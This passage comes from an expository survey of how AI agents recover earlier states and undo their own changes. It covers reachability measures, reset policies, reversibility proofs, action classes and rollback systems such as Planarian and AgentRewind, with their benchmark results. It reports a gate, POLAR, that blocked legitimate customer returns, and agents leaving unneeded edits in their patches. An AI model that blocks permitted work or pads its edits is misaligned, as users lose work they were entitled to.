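After Goel and colleagues moved the blocks in the first row back to "needed", 2,717 of the 15,191 blocks (about 18%) were still unneeded across the 6,724 patches in this part of the analysis. The total includes around 430 blocks for which the probes were inconclusive. The average share of unneeded blocks per patch is lower, at about 7.5%, because more than half of the patches had only one code block and the method always counts a lone block as needed.

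Whether agents over-edit more than developers depends on how unneeded code is identified. Judged by the tests alone, agents left slightly less of it than developers did. When the probes were added, agents did worse by 4.5 percentage points, although this comparison favours developers because it uses their own fixes to decide what was needed. The median model's patches changed 2.33 times as many lines as developers' patches, but 61% of the extra edits were to test files and only 21% were to code.

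Very little of the unneeded code was left over from debugging. Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks came from steps where the agent was exploring or trying things out, while 83% came from steps where it wrote the fix. The amount of unneeded code also varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved about the same share of tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task, compared with 0.34 for Sonnet.

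Agents are poor at finding unneeded code in their own patches. The researchers showed each patch to the model that wrote it, or to a closely related model, and asked it to justify every block and drop the rest. About 66% of the blocks the models dropped were unneeded, but the models found only 36% of all the unneeded blocks. An automatic method, which removed a block whenever the agent's tests and the project's existing tests still passed without it, found 67%. However, it was wrong about most of the blocks it removed, and 11% of the patches then failed the benchmark's tests. The method could run on only 2,495 of the patches.

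If removing any single block from a patch makes a test fail, the patch is like a minimal database repair and has the same weakness. In the first row of the table, more than a third of the probed blocks did something that the developer's fix also does but no test checked, so a patch trimmed this way could lose them. An agent repairing the billing program could delete the rule about books while trimming its patch to the lines the tests require.

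### Recovering the history itself

Some tasks explicitly require an agent to recover an earlier state, such as a lost Git commit. Git stores each commit as an object and normally finds it through a branch name. If no branch leads to a commit, it disappears from the visible history, but the object usually stays on disk for some time. An agent can search for it there and reattach it to a branch. Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of command-line tasks, includes one such task, `fix-git`. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports an average success rate on `fix-git` of 98.3% in version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench and 95.0% in version 2.1, across all tested combinations of agent and model.

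Databases often keep a comparable trace in a write-ahead log, where they record each change before making it in the main file. If the main file is outdated or damaged, a program may be able to rebuild the data by replaying the log. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists `db-wal-recovery` among the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and according to *Benchmarks as Software*, no task remained unsolved in version 2.1. *InfraBench* (2026), a separate set of 12 tasks about running computer infrastructure, includes a task with nearly the same name, on which five of the tested agent configurations averaged a perfect score.

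In these tasks, agents recover a state that actually existed, and they do well because the trace is nearly complete. The remaining danger is that the agent will destroy that trace. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a repository in which the agent has to restore teammates' lost commits and purge a leaked password from the history. The purge ends with Git deleting every object that no branch leads to, including the lost commits, so the agent has to reattach them first. A check that looked only for the password would pass an agent that had permanently deleted its teammates' commits.

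Git's history can also lose information that no object on the disk preserves. Agents often finish a session by handing over one large patch that mixes a bug fix, a new feature and some tidying. *AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether agents can divide such a patch back into sensible commits, so that someone can later revert one change and keep the others. It uses 800 patches, each made by merging two to eight consecutive commits by one author, drawn from ten Python projects. The agent receives the patch and the code before the changes, but not Git's history or the commit messages. It must sort the blocks of changed lines into commits and order the commits so that they apply cleanly.

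Every grouping that applies cleanly adds up to the same patch, so the agent has to choose among them using its prior, as with the log line that reads "database ready". Here the prior is its knowledge of how programmers usually divide their work.

It is easy to produce a history that applies, since even a single commit containing everything does. Every method except random grouping scored above 0.988 on that measure. Lin and colleagues compared the groupings with the developers' own using the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how many pairs of blocks are together in both groupings or apart in both. Identical groupings score 1, and chance agreement scores about 0.

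| Method | Agreement with the developers' commits |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 |
| GLM-5 | 0.43 |
| One commit per file | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.31 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 |

Two of the four models did worse than the simple rule of making one commit per file. Typical mistakes were grouping unrelated changes because they were in the same file and attaching a test to the nearest edit. Newer models may well do better, as GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's strongest, but they can't remove all of the difficulty because developers split changes differently. One developer keeps a small clean-up with the bug fix that prompted it and another separates the two, so Lin and colleagues treat the real history as one reasonable answer among several. The commits proposed by GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 matched each other more closely (0.59) than either model's matched the developers', which suggests that the models had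 learned a common custom rather than recovered what these particular developers did.

Following custom may be good enough for some purposes. Lin and colleagues also undid each proposed commit separately and reran the tests that the original changes had touched. If the history is well divided, a test should fail only when one particular commit is removed. Of the failures caused by undoing GPT-5.4's commits, 91.7% appeared under exactly one commit, compared with 92.2% for the developers' own commits. However, only 151 of the 800 cases had suitable tests, and a single giant commit would pass this check trivially, though removing it also breaks more tests. In those 151 cases, GPT-5.4's history was nearly as useful as the real one for isolating a change, so it comes close to satisfying the functional reading, but it differed substantially from the real history and so falls well short of the historical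 reading.

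## Whether a way back exists

An agent can restore an original state only if that state can be reached from the present one and the agent knows what it is. Either condition can hold without the other. The agents that sorted merged patches into commits could have written the developers' own history as easily as the ones they proposed, but they missed it because they didn't know what it was.

| | The agent knows the original | The agent doesn't know it |
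|---|---|---|
| A path exists | Deleted port line, with a backup | Deleted port line, with no record of the number |
| No path exists | Shattered glass vase, with a photograph | Burnt letter that nobody had read |

A path can also exist for one agent but not another. If an agent has a backup of the settings file but only an administrator may write to the directory, the administrator can restore the file but the agent can't, even though it knows the target.

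### Measuring the path

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, needed a measure of how easily an agent can get from one state to another, which they used to build a penalty for side effects. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi}\; E\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes slow routes count for less. A run that never arrives takes infinitely many steps and adds nothing. Reachability is therefore the best discounted chance of arriving that any policy can achieve. It can be computed backwards from the target:

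$$R(y;y) = 1, \qquad R(x;y) = \gamma \max_a \sum_{z} P(z \mid x, a)\, R(z;y) \quad \text{for } x \neq y$$

Let $x$ be the noon settings file and $y$ the state in which the port line is back and the service is running with it. Getting from $x$ to $y$ takes two steps, writing the line and restarting the service. With $\gamma = 0.9$, reachability is 1 at $y$, 0.9 when only the restart remains, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from $x$. If the target also requires that no customer has seen the error page that went up at ten o'clock, reachability is 0, because some customers have seen it and no action can change that.

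| Situation | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps always work | 0.81 | 1 |
| The restart works 80% of the time, and the agent can retry | 0.79 | 1 |
| The restart works 80% of the time, and a failure locks the agent out | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| The target requires that customers never saw the error page | 0 | 0 |

Setting $\gamma = 1$ ignores delay and leaves the best chance of ever arriving.

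The formula takes $y$ as given, so it measures only how reachable $y$ is. In the database example, the agent could set the port to any of the three candidates in two steps, and each has a reachability of 0.81. But the agent is only 60% sure that the original port was 5432, so if it chooses 5432, its discounted chance of restoring the original is 0.6 × 0.81, or about 0.49.

The result also depends on how much of the world $y$ includes. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, an agent can push a box to the right and then back, but it ends up on the other side of the box. The original state includes the agent's position, so it is strictly unreachable. Someone who cares only about the box would still call the push reversible, so $y$ should usually stand for a set of equivalent states.

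Computing reachability exactly requires a full model of what every action does. Agents rarely have one, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate whether an action is reversible.

### Learning to reset

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots to undo their own work. Each robot alternates between a forward policy, which attempts the task, and a reset policy, which tries to return it to its starting condition. The designer supplies a reward for each policy. For a "cheetah" robot running along a clifftop, the reset reward is high when the robot is standing near where it began.

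Training the reset policy also produces an estimate of reversibility. Let $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ be the reward that the reset policy can expect if the robot first takes action $a$. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, this is the probability that the reset will succeed. The program checks each action before the forward policy takes it. If

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) < Q_{\min}$$

it cancels the action and lets the reset policy take over. As the reset policy improves, more states pass the check, so the robot can go further from its starting point.

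The aim was to reduce manual resets, in which somebody has to put the robot back. On the clifftop, the robot needed about a tenth as many as with ordinary training, and its final score was higher. A robot pushing a puck needed half as many and reached the same score, though more slowly. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without making the task take longer to solve.

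A low value of $Q_{\text{reset}}$ may mean that no way back exists, or only that the robot hasn't learned one yet. The method can't tell which, and it requests a manual reset after a fixed number of failed attempts. The robot also has to fall off the cliff, or make a similar mistake, before it can learn to avoid the edge. Eysenbach and colleagues note that their method treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. They also expect real robots to have trouble telling whether a reset has succeeded, because they would have to rely on noisy sensors instead of the simulator's exact record of the starting state.

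The larger limit for restoration is that the reset reward already describes the target. *Time Reversal as Self-Supervision* (2018) also assumes a known target. Because wrecking a tidy scene is easier than tidying it, the robot starts from the goal state, disturbs objects at random, and learns from reversed recordings how to return to that state. A robot that arrives after the damage has no such recordings because it never saw the goal state.

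### Learning which state comes first

A person can tell that a film is running backwards when a smashed glass reassembles itself, because this doesn't happen in ordinary life. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) used this idea to detect irreversible actions. Their program learns only from recordings of an agent's behaviour, without rewards or human labels, by predicting which of two moments in a recording came first.

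Suppose an action takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$. Among recordings that contain both states, the program estimates the share in which $s'$ comes before $s$. This share is about half for a lamp being switched on, since people switch lamps on and off repeatedly, and zero for a glass being smashed. Grinsztajn and colleagues proved that the share is at least half the probability that the agent will return to $s$ after the action, so if it is near zero, the agent hardly ever returns. In some simple artificial tasks, agents that used the estimate never failed and caused no side effects, even without access to the task's reward.

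*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) lists several weaknesses in its method for estimating whether an action is reversible. The estimate can reflect the agent's habits, so if the agent rarely revisits a state, the program may label reversible actions as irreversible. The program compares only moments within a fixed window of time, so it can miss a way back that takes longer. It also applies one threshold to every kind of action, which designers may have to retune for each environment.

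The first of these weaknesses matters most here. Reachability depends on whether an agent could return under the best possible policy, but a recording shows only whether it did. Suppose a company's records contain many settings files that lost their port line, and nobody ever put the line back. The program would rate the deletion as irreversible, although anyone who knows the port number can retype the line in seconds.

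Sorstkins and colleagues replace the learned ordering with a count of how often the agent returns to a state within a chosen number of steps. This avoids training a classifier, but the count still depends on what the agent happens to do. They also add a rollback that returns the agent to its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected. In a standard test where an agent walks beside a cliff, the full method reduced falls by over 99.8%, and most of the benefit came from the rollback. But the simulator performs that rollback by resetting the agent's position, as if it had a snapshot for every step. The result therefore shows that undoing an action is useful when it is possible, but doesn't help an agent find out whether it is possible.

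People can also label some states directly. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier on a small number of human judgements about whether a state is reversible, so that it can classify other states. This method needed significantly fewer human interventions than earlier methods that learned without labels.

### Proving that an action can be undone

Automated planning is a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions. A planning program has an exact symbolic model that lists each action's preconditions (what must be true before the action) and effects, and it can sometimes use this model to prove that a way back exists.

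Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, distinguish two kinds of reversibility. Write $a(s)$ for the state that results from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\rho$ for a sequence of further actions. The action is reversible if

$$\text{for every } s \text{ there is a } \rho \text{ such that } \rho(a(s)) = s$$

and *uniformly* reversible if

$$\text{there is a } \rho \text{ such that, for every } s, \; \rho(a(s)) = s$$

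In both definitions, $s$ ranges over the states in which the action is possible, but the order of the two phrases differs. A reversible action can always be undone, though the agent may need to know the original state to choose the right plan, whereas a uniformly reversible action has one fixed "reverse plan" that works without that knowledge.

A command that sets the port in a file to 3000, whatever it was before, is reversible, because for every old port there is a command that restores it. If the port was 8080, for example, writing 8080 undoes the change. But the command isn't uniformly reversible, because files that differed only in their port are identical afterwards, so no fixed plan can restore them all. A command that replaces "8080" with "3000", and runs only if it finds "8080", is uniformly reversible, because the command itself contains the old value. Similarly, an editing tool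 that requires an agent to quote the text it replaces leaves the old text in the agent's log, where it can be used to undo the edit.

*Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) gives a simple test for whether an action is uniformly reversible, meaning that one reverse plan works in every state. The test covers actions that change only things named in their preconditions. Such an action is uniformly reversible if and only if some reverse plan involves nothing outside those preconditions. In the paper's example, a truck drives from A to B on a one-way road. If roads lead from B to C and from C to A, driving those two roads undoes the first drive, wherever the packages are. If no route leads from B to A, the drive is irreversible. If a truck can enter C only when C is empty, the reverse plan fails in some states, so the drive is no longer uniformly reversible.

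Without such restrictions, checking for reversibility is at least as hard as planning itself, and the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Morak and colleagues therefore propose incomplete algorithms, which find reverse plans for some of the relevant states but can miss plans that exist. A later paper, *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026), considers whether general action types, such as "load any package onto any truck", are reversible. No algorithm can decide every question of this kind, but searching for one fixed reverse plan that always works is no harder than it is for individual actions.

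A proof that an action is reversible is only as reliable as the model it uses. Most of this work assumes that actions always have the listed effects, though *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to uncertain outcomes. Suppose a program reads a settings file every minute and emails customers when the port is missing. If the model leaves out that program, a planner can prove that deleting the port setting is reversible, even though restoring it would not undo the emails.

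### Classes of action for software agents

Software agents act through tools whose effects are largely known in advance, so designers can label an action before an agent takes it. Three schemes do this for different purposes. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, wanted agents to cope when users change a request halfway through. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that blocks actions it can't find a way to undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) label tools so that operators can decide which actions need approval. All three schemes have a category for compensating actions, which make up for an earlier action without exactly reversing it, as a refund does.

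| What the action leaves behind | Zhai and colleagues | POLAR | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Idempotent | Not checked | R0, no effect |
| A change the agent can exactly undo | Reversible | Inverse, always or under a stated condition | R1, restorable |
| A change the agent can make up for at a cost | Compensable | Compensated, with a loss | R2, compensable |
| A change that takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort to undo | – | – | R3, hard to recover |
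| A permanent change | Irreversible | Uses something up, or has an outside effect | R4, irreversible |

Zhai and colleagues derive an "irreversibility cost principle" from their classes of actions, which applies when an earlier action conflicts with the user's new request. If the earlier action changed nothing, the agent can abandon it with no extra work. If it was reversible, the agent must perform the inverse action, and if it was compensable, the agent must perform a compensating one. If it was irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new request, however well it plans.

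Each case in the proof follows directly from the definition of its class, so the principle can't be used to determine which class a real action belongs to. The examples show that classifying an action can be hard. Setting a flag counts as reversible because the agent can unset it, but if the flag was already set, unsetting it leaves it different from its original state. Deleting unique data without a backup counts as irreversible, although the agent could write the same data again if it knew what they were. Only the second label depends on what the agent knows about the original state.

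In the experiments, a user contradicted something the agent had already done, and the agent went back only as far as the earliest costly conflict and replanned from there. With DeepSeek-V3, an older language model, this scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, close to the 3.17 for restarting, and discarded 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for restarting. The tools were simulated and correctly labeled, so the experiments tested what an agent can do with the classes once somebody has assigned them.

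POLAR looks for the way back itself. A person first writes down, for each tool that changes something, which other tool undoes it, under what conditions and at what loss. When an agent proposes an action, POLAR searches these entries for a sequence of inverse steps. It scores each step from 0 to 1 and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\rho) = \min_{u \in \rho} \phi(u)$$

It blocks the action if the score is below 0.80 or the search finds no complete sequence. In the test set, compensating steps that passed scored 0.81 or 0.855, so a slightly higher threshold would have excluded some of them.

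Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six small and medium-sized models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The task score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. POLAR worked best with weaker models in the airline tests, where Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.35 to 0.46. In the shop tests, Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 0.38 to 0.17. One of the tools POLAR blocked most often there was the one for returning delivered goods, because a return affects the outside world. A customer who returns something is trying to undo a purchase, so POLAR was blocking a form of restoration.

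The experiments give little evidence that the search for inverses caused the gains. In the airline tests, a version that accepted only exact inverses found none and so refused nearly every change, yet it raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Kang and colleagues also never ran the inverse sequences, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

### Three requirements for exact restoration

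An action belongs in R1 only if it meets Waghmare and Sufi's three requirements for exact restoration: a full record, the authority to write it back, and no outside observer. The record identifies the state to restore, and the other two requirements determine who can restore it. If this agent lacks permission, it can't restore the state itself, and if there is an outside observer, no one can restore it exactly.

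Deleting the port line belongs in R1 if the agent has a complete backup and write access, and nobody outside has acted on the broken file. The deletion belongs in R3 if only an administrator can write the file. An edit that published a password from the file belongs in R4, even with a perfect backup. When an action has several effects, the most serious one determines its class. An unknown tool starts in R4.

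Requiring a full record makes sense for a label that means exact restoration is possible, but the requirement doesn't account for partial knowledge of the original. An agent that has lost the database port but is 93% sure it was 5432 fails the requirement, as does an agent with no idea. The classes are therefore more useful for deciding whether to take a risky action than for judging a restoration after the damage, when only partial traces may remain.

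Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. Of the 203 tools that can change something, their registry puts 31 in R1 and 115 in R4. To check these labels, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six.

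| Class | Tools in the sample, by registry label | Reviewer's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 29 |
| R1 | 31 | 2 |
| R2 | 18 | 26 |
| R3 | 33 | 26 |
| R4 | 34 | 65 |

The registry classified 31 tools as guaranteeing exact restoration, but the reviewer classified only two that way. Their labels differed partly over whether outsiders might have observed a change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to allow for possible failures. The written definitions evidently allow different answers to these questions.

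The 51% match rate doesn't measure the registry's accuracy, because the reviewer's ratings may also be wrong. It also doesn't show how well independent reviewers would agree, because the reviewer, Sufi, co-authored the scheme and approved AI-proposed ratings for 139 of the tools in batches. At least one of those proposals was wrong, since it classed a browser search tool as harmless even though the tool has an option that writes a file. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, so the rate for the whole registry could be quite different.

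Sometimes no single label fits every use of a tool. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tabs and reopened them with the browser's own command. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a rich-text editor did not come back in any of them. The browsers were tested under different conditions, so the choice of browser may not explain the whole difference. The registry still puts closing a tab in R3 for every browser and every kind of text box.

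## Undoing a change without destroying later work

An agent can successfully undo a change and still do harm. For example, if it overwrites the noon settings file with the 09:00 text, it deletes the colleague's line. The four general methods of undoing a change treat later work differently.

| Method | What the agent needs | Reading of the target it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a snapshot | A complete earlier copy | Historical |
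| Run compensating actions in reverse order | A record of past actions and a way to make up for each | Functional, or counterfactual in favourable cases |
| Three-way merge | The versions just before and just after the damage | Counterfactual, if the later edits would have happened anyway |
| Replay history without the bad action | A log of all actions and what each depended on | Counterfactual |

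None of the four would correct the timeout, so an agent following the intended reading has to do that separately.

### Restoring a snapshot

To restore a snapshot, the agent writes the saved copy over the current file. The agent doesn't need to know what changed, so this works even when nobody understands the damage. But because the method doesn't distinguish the unwanted change from later work, it discards both.

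Frequent snapshots reduce the loss. In *ROLLBACK THE WORLD, KEEP THE REFLECTION*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) go back to the latest saved state that doesn't contain the cause of the failure. In their system, a language model first finds the stretch of history where things probably went wrong, then compares short summaries of the saved states within it. Going back to that state preserves as much earlier progress as possible, but loses any work done after the damage. For example, every copy of the settings file that contains `retries = 3` lacks the port line.

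A cautious agent can check whether the file still matches the damaged version, and restore the snapshot only if it does. At noon the check would fail because of the 11:00 edit. The colleague's line would be safe, but the port would still be missing.

### Running compensating actions in reverse order

Compensating actions change the present state instead of replacing it. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed using them for long database operations. A database normally groups changes into transactions, each of which happens completely or not at all, and a long transaction can keep other users waiting for the data it is using. A saga splits the long operation into a sequence of shorter transactions, and other people's transactions can run in between. If the third step of a saga fails, the database runs a compensating transaction for each step already completed:

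$$T_1,\; T_2,\; C_2,\; C_1$$

The action $C_1$ compensates for step $T_1$, and $C_2$ compensates for $T_2$. Their order matters because later steps often build on earlier ones. Suppose an agent changes a timeout from 300 to 60 ($T_1$) and then doubles it to 120 ($T_2$). $C_1$ writes 300 back, and $C_2$ halves the current value. Running $C_2$ first gives 60, and $C_1$ then restores the original 300. Running $C_1$ first gives 300, which $C_2$ then halves to 150.

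Whether later work survives depends on how the designer defines each compensating action. Suppose an agent wrongly adds 10 to a shop's stock count of 50, and a customer then buys 3 items, leaving 57. Resetting the count to 50 would erase the sale from it. Subtracting 10 gives 47, which matches the counterfactual reading because the shop would have had that count without the mistake.

Many actions have no such inverse. Course notes from the University of Washington give two examples of compensation: cancelling orders after the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices briefly collapsed, and offering free credit monitoring after a data breach at the University of Maryland. Credit monitoring doesn't make the data secret again, but at best it leaves the victims about as safe as they were before, which is restoration on the functional reading.

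SagaLLM (2025) applies the idea to groups of language-model agents that plan together. According to *Planarian*, SagaLLM can reverse changes to remote services but does not manage local files or running programs.

### Three-way merging

A three-way merge compares two versions of a file with a common base and combines the changes in each. Programmers normally use it when two people have edited copies of the same file, and the base is the version they both started from. To undo damage, the agent uses the version just after the damage as the base. One side is the current file, which differs from the base by the later work. The other side is the version just before the damage, which differs from the base only by the change that would undo the damage.

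For each line, let $b$ be its content in the base, $c$ its content in the current file and $p$ its content before the damage. The merge follows this rule:

$$\text{result} = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } p = b \text{ or } p = c \\ p & \text{if } c = b \\ \text{conflict} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the settings file, the base is the 10:00 version, and the two sides are the noon and 09:00 versions.

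| Line | Base (10:00) | Current (noon) | Before the damage (09:00) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `port` | absent | absent | 8080 | 8080 |
| `timeout` | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| `retries` | absent | 3 | absent | 3 |

The merged file restores the port line and keeps the colleague's line. `git revert` uses the same technique on whole commits. If the agent used the 09:00 version as the base instead, the merge would treat the missing port line as one of the current file's changes and leave it out.

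Now suppose the colleague noticed the missing port at 11:00 and typed `port = 9090`. The base then has no port line, the current file has 9090 and the old one has 8080, so the merge reports a conflict. The colleague may have chosen 9090 because another program had taken 8080, or may have guessed a number to get the service running. The three versions of the file don't show which, so the agent has to find out or ask.

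Merge programs for text also detect conflicts by position, regardless of what the lines mean. If the colleague had typed `retries = 3` at the top of the file, where the port line used to be, the program would report a conflict between two unrelated settings. If the colleague had instead worked around the missing port by adding `listen = 9090` at the bottom, the program would miss a real conflict and produce a file with two port settings. An agent should therefore start the service and check it even when the merge reports no conflicts.

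### Replaying history without the bad action

A merge repairs the file but doesn't undo what other programs did with the damaged version. Suppose a program read the settings file at 11:30 and sent the other machines a list of services and their ports. Because the port line was missing, the list left this service out. Merging the file at noon doesn't correct the list.

*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presents RETRO, a system that handles such knock-on effects. RETRO is designed to remove an attacker's changes from a computer while keeping everyone else's work. While the computer runs normally, RETRO records an action history graph, which shows what each action read and wrote. To repair the computer, it rolls back the direct effects of the bad action, then reruns the legitimate actions that those effects influenced.

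In the example, RETRO would roll back the deletion of the port line and rerun the 11:30 program, which would then produce a correct list. Programs that never read the settings file, or anything derived from it, would not need to run again. This method comes closest of the four to the counterfactual reading. The University of Washington notes describe the aim as "what the system should have been like".

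The method needs a detailed log that starts before the damage. It also works better for programs than for people, because the agent can't rerun what the colleague did that morning and has to assume that the colleague would have typed `retries = 3` anyway. Language-model agents are hard to replay too, because they may act differently the second time even if nothing relevant has changed. A replayed program may also resend any emails it sent the first time.

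### Recovery experiments with later edits

Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit. In eight of the trials, whole-file rollback erased a later edit.

| Later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Later edit erased | Stopped, later edit kept | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
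| On the same line | Later edit erased | Stopped, later edit kept | Stopped, later edit kept |

Each result was the same for all four test files, which differed only in their characters and line endings. The experiment therefore confirms how the methods behave, but does not show how often merging would succeed on real files.

A similar problem occurred in a database test. An agent's tool created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the recovery procedure then deleted the table. The database matched its original state, but the new row was gone. An evaluation that only compared those two states would have counted this as a complete success. When Waghmare and Sufi added a check for later changes, the procedure stopped and the row survived.

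A conditional reversal, which writes the old value back only if the row still contains what the agent put there, gave better results. It worked when nobody else had touched the database and when somebody had changed a different row. When somebody had changed the same row, the condition failed and the newer value stayed.

Undoing a Git commit also had unexpected effects. When the agent committed in the middle of a merge between two branches, the documented undo command restored the files and the branch but lost Git's markers for a merge in progress. In another test, a contributor made a commit after the agent's. The undo command moved the branch back by one commit, which removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file was still on the disk. Checking that the latest commit was the agent's own prevented the command from removing the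 wrong commit.

In all these experiments, the later edit was finished before the recovery began. Waghmare and Sufi did not test what happens when someone saves a file after the agent has checked it but before the agent writes to it. In that case, even a careful procedure could erase the new edit.

### Files, processes and remote services together

An agent's mistake often affects several systems. *Planarian* gives the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of what it changed. If the user restores only the local files, the report goes back to its earlier version while the database keeps the changes.

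Planarian combines snapshots with compensating actions to keep local and remote state consistent. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment on the local machine. To take a snapshot, Planarian waits for current commands to finish, freezes the sandbox, and saves its files and the memory of its running programs. It also records how many calls the agent has made to remote services. To roll back, it stops the sandbox, runs compensating actions in reverse order for the remote calls made after the snapshot, restores the files, and restarts the programs from their saved memory.

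For a database, Planarian prepares the compensation in advance. It wraps each change in a transaction that also saves the old contents of the affected rows and a list of any rows added. It can then undo the change by restoring the old contents and deleting the added rows. If Planarian can't make a request reversible this way, it rejects the request without running it. The prototype can compensate only for database commands, so an agent couldn't use it to take back a calendar invitation.

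Snapshots take little time because Planarian saves only what has changed since the last one. They added about 1% to the time for system-administration tasks and up to 3% for software-configuration and database tasks. Saving a full copy each time added 20% to the time for administration tasks and 59% for configuration tasks.

The researchers also let an agent use rollback to retry parts of computer games. Within 100 steps, it scored 15 times as much in Mario as an agent without snapshots, and 1.4 times as much in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Rollback doesn't account for all of the gain, because an agent that could never go back also scored higher than the one without snapshots when Planarian saved its game at every step. Saving may have altered the timing of the games.

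Planarian guarantees consistency only if nobody else changes the remote data the agent uses. If a colleague corrected a database row after the agent had altered it, restoring the saved contents would presumably erase the correction. Planarian is therefore better suited to an agent working alone than to one working on the shared settings file.

*AgentRewind* covers less of the environment but restores the agent's conversation along with its files. It saves both each time the model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier point, write a note about what it has learned and continue from there. AgentRewind can't undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes to running programs, but it avoids repeating them because it reloads the earlier conversation from a log instead of running the actions again.

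The researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of 5 to 12 requirements. After each attempt, the agent learned only the first requirement it had failed. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it could only continue from its current state and 87.8% with AgentRewind. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. Restarting from scratch with notes from earlier attempts did worse than continuing on that benchmark, at 70.8%.

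One task shows why the choice of restore point matters. The agent had to repair a program library for astronomical images, catalogue a set of images, and leave six deliberately malformed test files untouched. With one wrong setting, the catalogue program overwrote the six files with valid images. An agent that carried on made new malformed files. The library correctly rejected them, but they didn't match the originals, so the agent had achieved a functional restoration when the task required a historical one. An agent that restarted recovered the originals every time but lost its repairs to the library, and none of its 26 restarts met every requirement. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs and finished the task.

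### What the agent should remember

After a rollback, the agent's history may no longer match the world. Suppose an agent adds a port setting to a file and receives a message that the file has been saved, but the user then restores an earlier version. If the message stays in the agent's history, the agent may assume that the setting is still there. But if the system removes all record of the attempt from the history, the agent may make the same mistake again.

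*AgentRewind* tested this by leaving out one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Files restored and note kept, but conversation not rewound | 65.9% |
| No rewinding, agent simply continues | 62.2% |
| Files and conversation restored, but no note | 51.2% |
| Conversation rewound and note kept, but files not restored | 43.9% |

The last version did much worse than never rewinding. The agent lost most of its record of the changes it had made, but the changes remained in the files.

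Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied such mismatches in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. Their first experiment used 319 cases in which an agent filling in a plan had saved a wrong value. They paused the task at that point, edited the agent's history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They then measured how many of the next few entries ended up correct.

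With the original history, 50% of those entries were correct. When the researchers added a truthful note that identified the error and gave the right value, the share rose to 66%, compared with 51% for a note of the same length with no useful information. When they rewrote the history so that the agent seemed to have saved the right value originally, the share fell to 44%. Both the note and the rewritten history contained the right value, but the rewritten history gave the agent no reason to think anything needed fixing.

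The second experiment varied the state of a database as well as the agent's history. After the agent tried to make a change, the researchers chose separately whether the change was present in the database and whether the history showed success or failure.

| | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is absent | 28% of tasks completed | 45% |
| The change is present | 49% | 38% |

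Agents did better when the history was true. The researchers repeated the test with six more models, and six of the eight models clearly showed the same pattern. The wording of the two reports may explain part of the difference, because only the failure report said explicitly that no data had changed. In the first experiment, too, the truthful note differed from the rewritten history in position and apparent author as well as in truth.

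Restoring files without updating the conversation leaves a success report for a change that is no longer there, which is the worst combination in the table. According to Anthropic's documentation, rewinding files in its coding agent, Claude Code, leaves the conversation intact. Planarian also keeps the conversation, but it tells the agent about the rollback and describes the restored state. Pakhomov and colleagues' results with the truthful note suggest that this notice is useful, though they did not test rollback tools.

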